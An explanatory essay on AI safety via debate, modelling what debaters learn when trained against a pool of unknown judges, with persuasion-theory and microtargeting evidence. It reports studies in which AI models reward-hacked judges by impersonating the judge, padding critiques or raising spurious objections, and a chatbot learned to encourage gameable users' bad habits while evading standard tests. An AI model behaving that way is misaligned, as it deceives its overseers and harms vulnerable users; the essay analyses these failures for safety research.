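# Training AI debaters against a pool of judges instead of a single judge

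## What does training debaters against many judges mean?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer on their own. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and argue over a few turns. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which training then rewards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal to Irving and colleagues in 2018.

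Training usually runs by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and learns from the judge's verdicts. Each verdict makes the model slightly more likely to argue the way the winner did, and its opponent improves at the same pace because it is the same model. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often.

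Debate training depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A debater who makes a false claim has to keep it consistent with everything an equally capable opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and show it to the judge. If this holds, telling the truth is the easier way to win, and a judge who could never have worked out the answer can still see which debater was caught in a lie. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater who wins by exploiting a weakness in the judge is rewarded as much as one who wins by telling the truth.

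Evidence that debate helps judges is mixed, even on questions with right answers. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. About half of them had started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

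### A question with no answer key

Suppose the two debaters argue over whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Some potential judges put public health first, and others put personal liberty first. Both groups can accept every figure in the same air-quality study and still vote for different debaters without either group making a mistake, because they give different weight to clean air and the freedom to drive where they like.

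How far pollution would fall and how the change would affect shops are factual questions, and if a debater invents a number for either, the opponent may expose it. Once the debaters agree on the facts, they can only disagree about what matters more, and there is no answer key for that. "Judge accuracy", the standard measure in debate research, therefore has no meaning for this part of the verdict.

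The conditions under which debate is known to help also become hard to state. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates over code and logic puzzles without training any debaters. A critic helped a weak judge only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Nobody can be better than a liberty-first judge at telling whether liberty is the right answer, at least not in the sense that Elasky and colleagues measured. They leave open whether their result carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

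### Who the debater is arguing to

In the simplest arrangement, a fixed judge (the same person or model) decides every debate. The alternative is to draw a judge for each debate from a judge pool, which contains different types of judge in set proportions. Judges of the same type respond to arguments in the same way, and the pool in the car-ban example has two types. The organisers may or may not tell the debater which type they have drawn. An unknown judge is one whose type is hidden from the debater, though the debater knows the pool. From here on, "training against many judges" means training against unknown judges.

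Debate research normally defines a win rate for one judge. For example, in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two debater models argue before one judge model, and a debater's win rate is the share of debates in which that judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. With a pool, the win rate must also be averaged over the judges. Let p be the share of health-first judges. Let H(a) be the chance that a health-first judge sides with a debater who uses argument a against a given opponent, and let L(a) be the same chance for a liberty-first judge.

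| Arrangement | What the debater can do | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed health-first judge | Fit one argument to that judge | H(a) |
| Judge from a pool, type announced | Use argument a for one type and b for the other | p·H(a) + (1 − p)·L(b) |
| Unknown judge | Use one argument for whoever turns up | p·H(a) + (1 − p)·L(a) |

If the judge always put health first, the debater in favour of the ban would presumably learn to lead with asthma and road injuries. Its opponent would learn to talk about health as well, perhaps about frail patients who could no longer reach a clinic by car. Both would stop arguing about liberty, since it wouldn't help them win. If the organisers announce the judge's type, the debater can prepare two speeches and give the one that suits the judge.

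Because the debater doesn't know which type of judge it will face, it has to give the same speech to either. It can aim the speech at the more common type, include something for each type, or look for an argument that works on both. Which option the reward favours depends on p and on the shapes of H and L. The debater doesn't need to be told any of these, because it learns from thousands of verdicts during training.

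### What a fixed judge teaches

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens with one judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's verdicts supply the training reward. Reward hacking means learning to collect that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

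The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team did not train. In the single-player baseline, a model in the role of "Alice" wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played "Bob", who read Alice's solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. The team sampled the judge eight times for each solution. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team withheld the answer key from both training set-ups and used it to measure the judge's errors.

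In the baseline, Alice's reward kept climbing while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The judge also got steadily worse, which Kenton and colleagues measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. Alice had learned to trick the judge by declaring problems flawed and by inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90% of her answers.

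Adding Bob kept the judge's correlation with the truth stable for much longer. Peak accuracy reached 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, though, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on Alice's role.

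In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew steadily longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards verbose answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the team's post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and the good results came from this version. Bob still used bold type and capitals and quibbled over the wording of problems. One of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it made no difference because he was rewarded for attacking.

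Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 shows more clearly how a critic can mislead the judge. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn them with spurious objections, and the judge came to reject more and more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. This difference in difficulty may explain why judging deteriorated in that study but held up in Kenton and colleagues' own. It doesn't explain why the critic exploited the judge at all, since Kenton and colleagues also found this until they restricted the critic. They regard such exploitation as the default outcome of debate training with current models.

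How far the exploitation goes depends on the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against one frozen judge at a time, with no opponent. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen2.5 family, the judge accepted 91% of the smallest model's held-out answers after training, up from 57%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed flat. The smallest model barely improved even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence against training with judges in general. The difference between the two judges is more informative, because the same training went much further wrong with the smaller one.

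Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people sided with the debater who used an argument built on a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 trials (62%). The kind of reasoning they gave for their verdicts did not protect them, even when they relied on physical evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. A pool with a fixed mix of two judge types is also a fixed provider of reward, so replacing one judge with many can't be expected to end exploitation by itself. It does change which flaws are worth exploiting. A trick that works only on health-first judges brings less reward as their share of the pool falls, but if both types have a weakness for long answers, exploiting it brings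 the same reward whatever the mix.

### When several votes are still one judge

The eight votes in the Kenton experiment all came from the same model with the same instructions and differed only by chance, so they don't make up a pool of judges. Averaging them gives a steadier estimate of H(a) but no estimate of L(a). If a padded critique sways seven of the eight votes, all seven reflect the same weakness in the model. Eight persona judges, language models instructed to judge as people with given beliefs would, might supply the missing variety.

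A single judge model can, in principle, act more like a pool. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on verdicts that human participants had given in earlier debate studies, and used the model's confidence in a debater as that debater's reward. Suppose a judge were fine-tuned the same way on a divided public's verdicts about car bans. If its confidence matched the share of that public an argument would win over, a debater trained on it would have the same incentive as one facing unknown judges. The number of judge models therefore matters less than whether the reward reflects the disagreement. Arnesen and colleagues' own experiment used questions with right answers, so their judge had no split over values to learn.

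### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could train separate copies of one model by self-play, each on a different pool of judges, one with nine health-first judges in ten, one with six in ten, and one with an even split. They would hide the judge's type in every debate and compare the arguments that the copies end up making. No published experiment of this kind had been found by October 2026. Carro and colleagues write that existing debate experiments rely on a single judge per instance.

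Their own study comes close in some respects. They varied the judges' prior beliefs, hid those beliefs from the debaters, and had some judges decide in groups. But the debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, received no training, so they had no chance to learn to adapt their arguments to the mix of judges. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) has the same limit. Seven judge models each scored a tournament among the same four debaters, and six produced the same ranking. That suggests debating strength carries over from one judge to another when the questions have answers. It doesn't show which appeals debaters would have learned from a mixed pool, because the judges only scored debaters that were already finished.

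The nearest case of a varied audience shaping the training is outside debate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for 20 persona judges. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and El and Zou trained it on the one that most of the personas preferred. In the election task, one trained Llama model did 4.9 percentage points better than an even split against its untrained version, and the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Some kind of harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, although the same Llama model became more truthful in its social media posts.

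El and Zou's experiment shows that pressure to please a mixed audience can reward falsehood. It did not measure the effect of the mixture itself, because the proportion of each persona stayed fixed. It also had no opponent to answer false claims. The twenty personas decided each contest by majority vote, which gives a writer a different incentive from a single unknown judge. For now, predictions of what a particular pool would teach debaters have to rely on explicit models, debates in which only the judges vary, and research on how people are persuaded and how they vote.

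## What does a debater lose by not knowing the judge?

With any number of judge types in the pool, the expected win rate of an argument a against an unknown judge is:

W(a) = Σ qₜ · Pₜ(a)

Here qₜ is the share of judge type t in the pool, Pₜ(a) is the chance that a judge of that type sides with a debater who uses argument a, and the sum runs over all types. With two types, the sum is p·H(a) + (1 − p)·L(a), as in the car-ban example. Self-play pushes the debater towards the argument with the largest W(a). A type that makes up 2% of the pool can move W(a) by at most two percentage points, however strongly its members feel about the argument.

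### Sixty health-first judges, forty liberty-first

Suppose 60% of the judges in the pool put health first and 40% put liberty first. The debater in favour of the ban can give one of three speeches. The health appeal is about asthma and road injuries. The liberty appeal is about children, cyclists and people without cars, who would gain the freedom to move around the centre. The general argument is that a similar city tried a ban for a year and most residents and shopkeepers then wanted to keep it, which gives both types of judge some reason to agree. The opponent gives the same speech in every debate.

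| Speech | Health-first judge (60%) | Liberty-first judge (40%) | Win rate over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health appeal | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Liberty appeal | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| General argument | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Best speech for each type, if the debater knows the type | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The health appeal's win rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, and the other rows are calculated the same way. Against an unknown judge, the debater does best with the general argument, which wins 62% of the time. If the organisers announced the judge's type, the debater would give each type the matching appeal and win 90% of the time, so not knowing the judge lowers its win rate by 28 percentage points.

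For any pool and any set of arguments, the cost is

C = Σ qₜ · maxₐ Pₜ(a) − maxₐ Σ qₜ · Pₜ(a)

The first term is the average result when the debater uses the best argument for each judge type. The second is the best average result the debater can get by using one argument for all types. Decision theorists call the difference between the two terms the expected value of perfect information. It can't be negative, because a debater who knows the judge's type can ignore it.

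Two debaters can lose nearly the same amount on average but with very different losses for each type of judge. Without the general argument, the debater would use the health appeal, and C would be 0.30 instead of 0.28. It would lose nothing with health-first judges and 0.75 with liberty-first ones, whereas the general argument loses 0.28 with each type. So a difference of two percentage points in win rate determines whether the debater gives up on persuading 40% of its judges or tries to persuade all of them.

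The loss C also depends on how mixed the pool is. When nine in ten judges are health-first, the health appeal wins with probability 0.825 and C falls to 0.075, because a debater that treats every judge as health-first is wrong about only one in ten.

The amount of disagreement among the judges doesn't show how much a debater loses by not knowing the judge. Suppose that health-first judges side with the ban 70% of the time after a dull speech and liberty-first judges 20% of the time, and that a good speech raises both figures by ten percentage points. The two types still disagree sharply about the ban, but the same speech is best for both, so knowing the judge doesn't help the debater. For C to be large, an argument that works well on one type has to work badly on another. How often real audiences behave like that is an empirical question, and the 0.90 and 0.15 in the table are only assumed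 values. They also depend on the opponent not adapting. An opponent who knew the judge's type would tailor its own speech, and the debater probably couldn't keep winning 90% of the time.

### One message for everyone

Economists study a closely related problem using Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as the quality of a product, and chooses how much of it to reveal. The receiver updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the action it prefers. With several receivers, the sender may be able to send each a private message or may have to send everyone the same public one.

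*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) illustrates the public case with a three-voter election. A candidate holds position A, B or C, each equally likely, and only the campaign knows which. Voter 1 wants A, voter 2 wants B and voter 3 wants C. Electing the candidate is worth +1 to the voter who wants the candidate's position and −1 to the others. Electing the rival is worth −1/4 to every voter. If the campaign says nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from the candidate and prefers the rival. If it reveals the position, the candidate gets one vote.

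The campaign can do better by truthfully ruling out one position, picked at random from the two that the candidate does not hold. Voters who hear "not A" know that B and C are equally likely. Voters 2 and 3 each expect 0 from the candidate, which beats −1/4, so they vote for the candidate, while voter 1 votes for the rival. The candidate gets two of the three votes every time.

The same payoffs determine how much the campaign loses by not knowing its audience. Suppose one voter, drawn at random, decides the election alone. If the campaign can't tell who it is, its best option is still the announcement above, which wins two times in three. If it knows that the voter is voter 1, it can instead recommend the candidate every time the position is A and five times in six when it isn't. A voter who hears the recommendation then puts the chance of A at 3/8, expects −1/4 from the candidate, and is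 indifferent. By the usual convention, an indifferent voter follows the recommendation, so the campaign wins whenever it makes one, which is eight times in nine. Not knowing the voter therefore lowers the campaign's chance of winning by 8/9 − 2/3, or about 0.22.

A speech to an unknown judge is therefore a public message, even if only one person hears it. This parallel helps show where the loss comes from, but debate differs from the model in two important ways.

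The sender commits in advance to a publicly known rule for what it will disclose. "Not A" persuades voters 2 and 3 because they know that the campaign picks evenly between the two true announcements. A debater makes no such commitment, so a judge who hears about asthma cannot know what the debater would have said if the asthma figures had been bad.

The sender also has no opponent. In the election, a rival who could prove the candidate's position would announce it, and the campaign would win one time in three whether or not it knew the voter, because knowing the voter had helped only by letting the campaign keep the position vague in a useful way. An opponent helps less when judges differ in their values. It can reveal a fact that the debater left out of the health appeal, but it can't prove to a health-first judge that liberty matters more.

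Researchers have also studied senders who must learn about their audience as they go. In *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021), a sender writes privately to several receivers in each round and learns their types only afterwards. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a shopping platform whose customers also read a review site that the platform cannot see. Both papers measure the sender's loss as regret, the gap between what it earned and what a better-informed sender would have earned. In the second paper, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4 at worst. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

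In the shopping example, the better-informed sender is a platform that knows how the review site works but not what this customer read there. Castiglioni and Marchesi's team compare their sender with one that picks the best single disclosure rule in hindsight and has to use it in every round. Neither comparison includes C. A debater in training starts out knowing neither the pool nor the judge, and thousands of verdicts can teach it only about the pool. In the car-ban example, training can therefore bring the debater up to 0.62 but not to 0.90, however long the training runs.

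Training may not even reach 0.62. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal public message, even when each voter has only two options. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and a debate with two types of judge is much easier. With dozens of types, a debater could plausibly settle on an argument much worse than the best one, and so lose more than C.

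### What models do when they know who is judging

All of this assumes that a debater would use information about the judge if it had it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, with four language models: GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked each model for its own view five times. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its mind, which left 145.

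Next they told each model that it would argue before a judge, that its goal was to convince that judge, and that it could choose its side. In one condition, the prompt described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's view. For example, a model that thought people should do their duty and leave punishment to others might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the judge.

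All four models abandoned their own view much more often when they had a description of the judge, and rarely did so without one. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) both in debates and in consultancy, where a single model tries to persuade a judge who asks questions. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while the two GPT models switched more in debates.

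Nobody had trained these models on verdicts, so a debater may start its training already inclined to tailor its case to any judge it is told about. The experiment doesn't show that tailoring wins, however, because Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates without playing a persona. It was told to be objective, even when a debater had switched sides to please a vigilante.

Switching may even have hurt. All four models did better when they argued for their own views, even though another model, GPT-5-chat, compared the arguments directly and generally found the insincere ones clearer, more relevant and better supported. The judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, it picked the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though the debaters kept changing. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs largely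 determined its verdicts. If so, the wrong description of the judge made these debaters lose debates they could have won, much as a debater can lose by appealing to liberty before a judge who puts health first.

The evidence on whether training itself produces tailoring comes from outside debate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a chatbot for people with personal problems such as gambling or heavy drinking. A second model played the users and rated the replies. Training reinforced the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the lowest-rated sixteenth. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their bad habits, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation opened with a short profile that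 described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else proper advice. The profile showed which type of user the chatbot was talking to, so it could achieve the first term of C by giving each type its best reply, however small that type's share of users. If it had been forced to give everyone the same reply, encouraging those habits would have scored badly on W(a), because a reply that pleases 2% of users and puts off the other 98% has a terrible average.

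A debater without a profile of the judge can't tailor its tricks to that judge, so its incentives are like those of a model rated by paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can benefit only from tricks that work on average across all annotators. They name one exception, annotators who talk to the model themselves, because the conversation reveals information about them.

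A follow-up experiment shows that the chatbot needed little conversation to tell the two types of user apart. The team gave both types identical opening messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. It still learned the harmful behaviour, which appeared in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In that 20%, it had mistaken the user for a gameable one. A debater could pick up similar clues from a judge who asks questions, but not from one who reads in silence. Hiding the judge's label is therefore not enough if the judge's behaviour reveals it. In the car-ban example, a debater that could guess the type correctly four times in five would raise its win rate from 0.62 to 0.75.

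Keeping the debater from knowing its judge may also make misconduct easier to catch. In the version with 2% gameable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the untrained one on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, because almost nothing in those tests resembled a gameable user. A debater that has to give every judge the same speech can't reserve a trick for a few of them, so whatever it has learned to do should appear in an ordinary sample of its debates.

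### How much tailoring gains with people

The researchers built the chatbot's simulated users to differ from one another. Real people may differ less in what persuades them. Trials of political microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what is known about the recipient, give some idea of how much they differ.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a trial that matches the payoff table unusually well. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four American policy issues while participants waited. Some participants read a message fitted to between one and nine of their own traits, such as age, education and party, some read one fitted to traits they didn't have, and others read the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about them. These correspond to the right appeal, the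 wrong appeal and the general argument in the car-ban debate. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people's support, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to the wrong traits | Not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
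| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Overall, messages written for no particular reader did at least as well as messages fitted to the reader's traits (6.20 versus 4.83). That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.226), but on China and NATO the unfitted message was clearly better. More personal data didn't help either, as each extra trait added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. Guessing the traits wrong may be worse than not guessing at all, since messages fitted to the wrong traits had about half the effect of unfitted ones (p = 0.016).

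Taken literally, these figures would give a negative value for C, the loss from not knowing the judge, but C cannot be negative by definition. The figures come out this way because GPT-4 had to use what it knew about the reader. A debater rewarded for winning could give the general argument even to a judge it recognised, and would learn to do so if that argument won more often.

Other trials have found that tailoring does help. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that targeted messages persuaded people more than untargeted ones. The advantage varied a good deal between the two main policies tested, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting on a single attribute worked as well as targeting on several. If that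 carries over to debate, telling a debater the judge's type would provide most of the benefit of a detailed profile.

Results from AI-written messages are just as divided. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that messages shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no demonstrable benefit from customising them. However, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three studies that adverts matched to people's personalities remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small but consistent gains from matching adverts to personality across four studies. It estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would win over about 2,490 more people in every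 100,000, and replacing the worst match with the best would win over 11,405 more.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compares. The estimate of 11,405 is the difference between the right appeal and the wrong one, which in the car-ban example is 0.90 against 0.15. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* also compares opposing appeals, and finds that liberal readers would give slightly more money to a politician who used the liberal message than to one who used the conservative message (about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism). But a debater that doesn't know its judge can still use the general argument, so the relevant comparison for C is between the matched appeal and the best unmatched one. Hackenburg and Margetts and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* both made that comparison, and neither found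 a gain from matching.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The personality studies counted someone as won over if they rated the advert's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. People may well find an advert persuasive because it sounds like them and still not change their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for the policy itself, which is closer to what a judge decides. But no opponent answered their messages and nobody had to pick a winner, so 4.83 points of support can't be converted into a win rate.

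The room for tailoring also varies by political issue. Support for renewable energy was already very high, and no message moved it much. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite a body of research finding that persuasive messages move people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. If so, real audiences would be more like the two types who disagree about the ban but respond to the same speech, and C would be small.

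I would not be so quick to apply this to trained debaters, because it isn't clear why GPT-4's tailoring failed.

 

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is listening, in which case C is close to zero and training won't change that. They also suggest that GPT-4 may not know what people in a given group believe, or may stereotype each group and put its members off. A debater that knew the judge's type and trained on thousands of verdicts could correct these last two faults by trial and error, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with its gameable users. For such a debater, the trials with GPT-4 would understate what it loses when the organisers hide the judge's type.

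## When does it pay to appeal to the majority of judges?

In the car-ban example, where 60% of judges put health first, the health appeal won 60% of debates and the general argument won 62%. A slightly larger majority would have reversed the order. To find the point where it flips, let q be the share of the most common judge type. Suppose the majority appeal wins with probability h before that type and l before everyone else, while the general argument wins with probability g before any judge. The majority appeal does better when

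q·h + (1 − q)·l > g, or equivalently q > (g − l) / (h − l)

With h = 0.90, l = 0.15 and g = 0.62, the threshold is 0.47 / 0.75, or about 63%. A debater trained on a pool with 60% health-first judges should learn the general argument, and one trained on a pool with 70% should learn the health appeal. The liberty appeal has the same figures with the two types of judge swapped, so the general argument is the best of the three speeches when the health-first share is between 37% and 63%.

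The threshold falls when the majority appeal puts off the other judges less:

| Majority appeal's win rate with the other type (l) | Share the majority type needs |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 69% |
| 0.15 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 53% |
| 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 30% |

Once l passes 0.34, the threshold drops below half. One type always makes up at least half of a two-type pool, so if l is above 0.34 for both appeals, the general argument is never the best choice. A debater that learns to talk about asthma without annoying liberty-first judges therefore has more reason to build its case on asthma. A better general argument raises the threshold, to 73% if g rises from 0.62 to 0.70.

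If h is no higher than g, no majority is large enough to make appealing to it worthwhile. The threshold therefore matters only for debaters who can tailor their arguments better than GPT-4 did in Hackenburg and Margetts's trial.

Near the threshold, the better speech may also be hard to find through training. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 62% one by two standard errors takes about 4,800 debates with each speech. Two debaters trained on the same 60/40 pool could plausibly end up with different speeches because of luck in the early verdicts.

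### Undecided judges are worth more than safe ones

The threshold applies to a choice between finished speeches. But self-play mostly changes a speech a little at a time, so we also need to know which judges the debater should target when it can make one passage slightly more persuasive.

Suppose judges respond logistically. For each judge type, a score s sums up everything that inclines a judge of that type towards the debater, and the chance of winning that judge is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The curve is steepest at p = 0.5 and flattens out towards 0 and 1. A small rise in s increases p by p(1 − p) times the rise, so its value over the whole pool is proportional to

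q · p(1 − p)

where q is now the share of whichever type the passage is meant for.

Suppose 70% of the judges in a pool side with the debater 95% of the time, and the other 30% side with it half the time. The majority's weight is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.033, and the minority's is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. A passage that adds 0.2 to the score would raise the overall win rate by about 0.6 percentage points if it worked only on the majority, and by 1.5 points if it worked only on the minority. The debater has more to gain from the minority because the majority already sides with it almost every time.

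This needn't be true at the start of training. If the debater began with an even chance of winning with both types of judge, the majority would carry more weight because it is larger. The minority starts to carry more weight once the debater's win rate with the majority reaches about 88%. Under this model, a debater whose training stopped early would seem to appeal only to the majority, though after some thousands more verdicts it would be working to win over the minority.

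A minority that almost never sides with the debater gets less weight. If the 30% did so only one time in twenty, their weight would be 0.014, less than half the majority's. In the 60/40 example, a debater who makes the health appeal wins 90% of health-first judges and 15% of liberty-first judges, so the weights are 0.054 and 0.051. Improving the speech for the liberty-first judges is worth nearly as much as improving it for the majority, even though there are fewer of them and most vote against the debater.

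All of this assumes that a win rate of 0.5 means each judge of that type is undecided. It could also mean that half of them are firmly for the ban and half firmly against, and then a slightly better passage would change no votes. Those would be two judge types, since they respond differently to the same speech. Sorting judges by their values alone can therefore mislead us about where a debater will put its effort.

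Economists have a well-known model of the same incentive. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, imagined two parties that promise money to some groups of voters and tax other groups to pay for it. Each voter weighs the money against a liking for one party that has nothing to do with it. The parties know how these likings vary within each group but can't observe any single voter's, much as a debater knows the pool but not the judge. Each party tries to maximise its expected lead in votes. (The median voter theorem, which is about competition along a single scale, doesn't cover promises to many separate groups.)

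In equilibrium, both parties promise the same transfers, and an extra dollar per person would gain the same expected number of votes per person in every group. That number depends on how much voters value a dollar and how likely they are to be nearly indifferent between the parties. If voters value money alike and groups differ only in how far they lean towards a party, both parties favour the groups that lean least. For example, if low earners lean towards one party, high earners towards the other and middle earners towards neither, the middle earners end up with the highest net income. In the logistic version of the model, the likelihood of being nearly indifferent is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of voting for a given party.

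Group size does not affect that result, because a transfer to a group twice as large wins twice the votes but also costs twice the money. In a debate, a sentence takes the same time however many judges it persuades, so the formula still depends on each judge type's share of the pool.

A speech also differs from a transfer because every judge hears all of it. The voters in Lindbeck and Weibull's model care only about their own money, but a judge who puts health first also hears the passage on liberty and may dislike it. With weights of 0.075 for the undecided 30% and 0.033 for the majority, a small concession to the undecided judges still helps the debater unless it lowers the majority's score by more than about 2.25 times what it adds to the minority's.

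### What training learns when nobody records the judge's type

A debater rewarded directly for verdicts responds to these weights without being told them. Many systems learn from people less directly. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and the scores serve as the training reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the reward model's input omits something that affected the comparisons, called hidden context in the paper. An unrecorded judge type is a clear example.

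They prove that the reward model then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure named after an equivalent voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average chance that it beats an alternative when a randomly drawn person compares the two. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

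Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but it loses four out of five comparisons. This problem is not limited to Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no deterministic method can always use such comparisons to rank outputs by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

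Their Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of outputs, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Debate doesn't draw pairs uniformly. A speech for the car ban is only compared with speeches against it, and in self-play, training makes some of the opponent's speeches more likely than others.

The first mismatch does little harm. As long as every speech for the ban faces the same mix of opposing speeches, a reward model fitted in the usual way will still rank the speeches for the ban by average win rate. The second matters more because the average depends on the opponent's current speeches, so a speech can drop in the ranking even if the judges don't change.

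A debater trained directly on verdicts is rewarded for its win rate, so no theorem is needed here. The Pell Grant loses because comparisons record what people chose and not how much it mattered to them, and the same is true of verdicts. One liberty-first judge may find the health appeal slightly weak, and another may find it contemptuous of everything she cares about, but if both vote against it, the debater loses one vote from each. A debater that has already lost the votes of one type of judge therefore has almost no incentive to avoid offending those judges further.

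Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their ideas on real preference data. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies, and in the other half the less harmful one. The team then used reward models to compare pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the unsafe reply 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves without labels showing which half each comparison came from.

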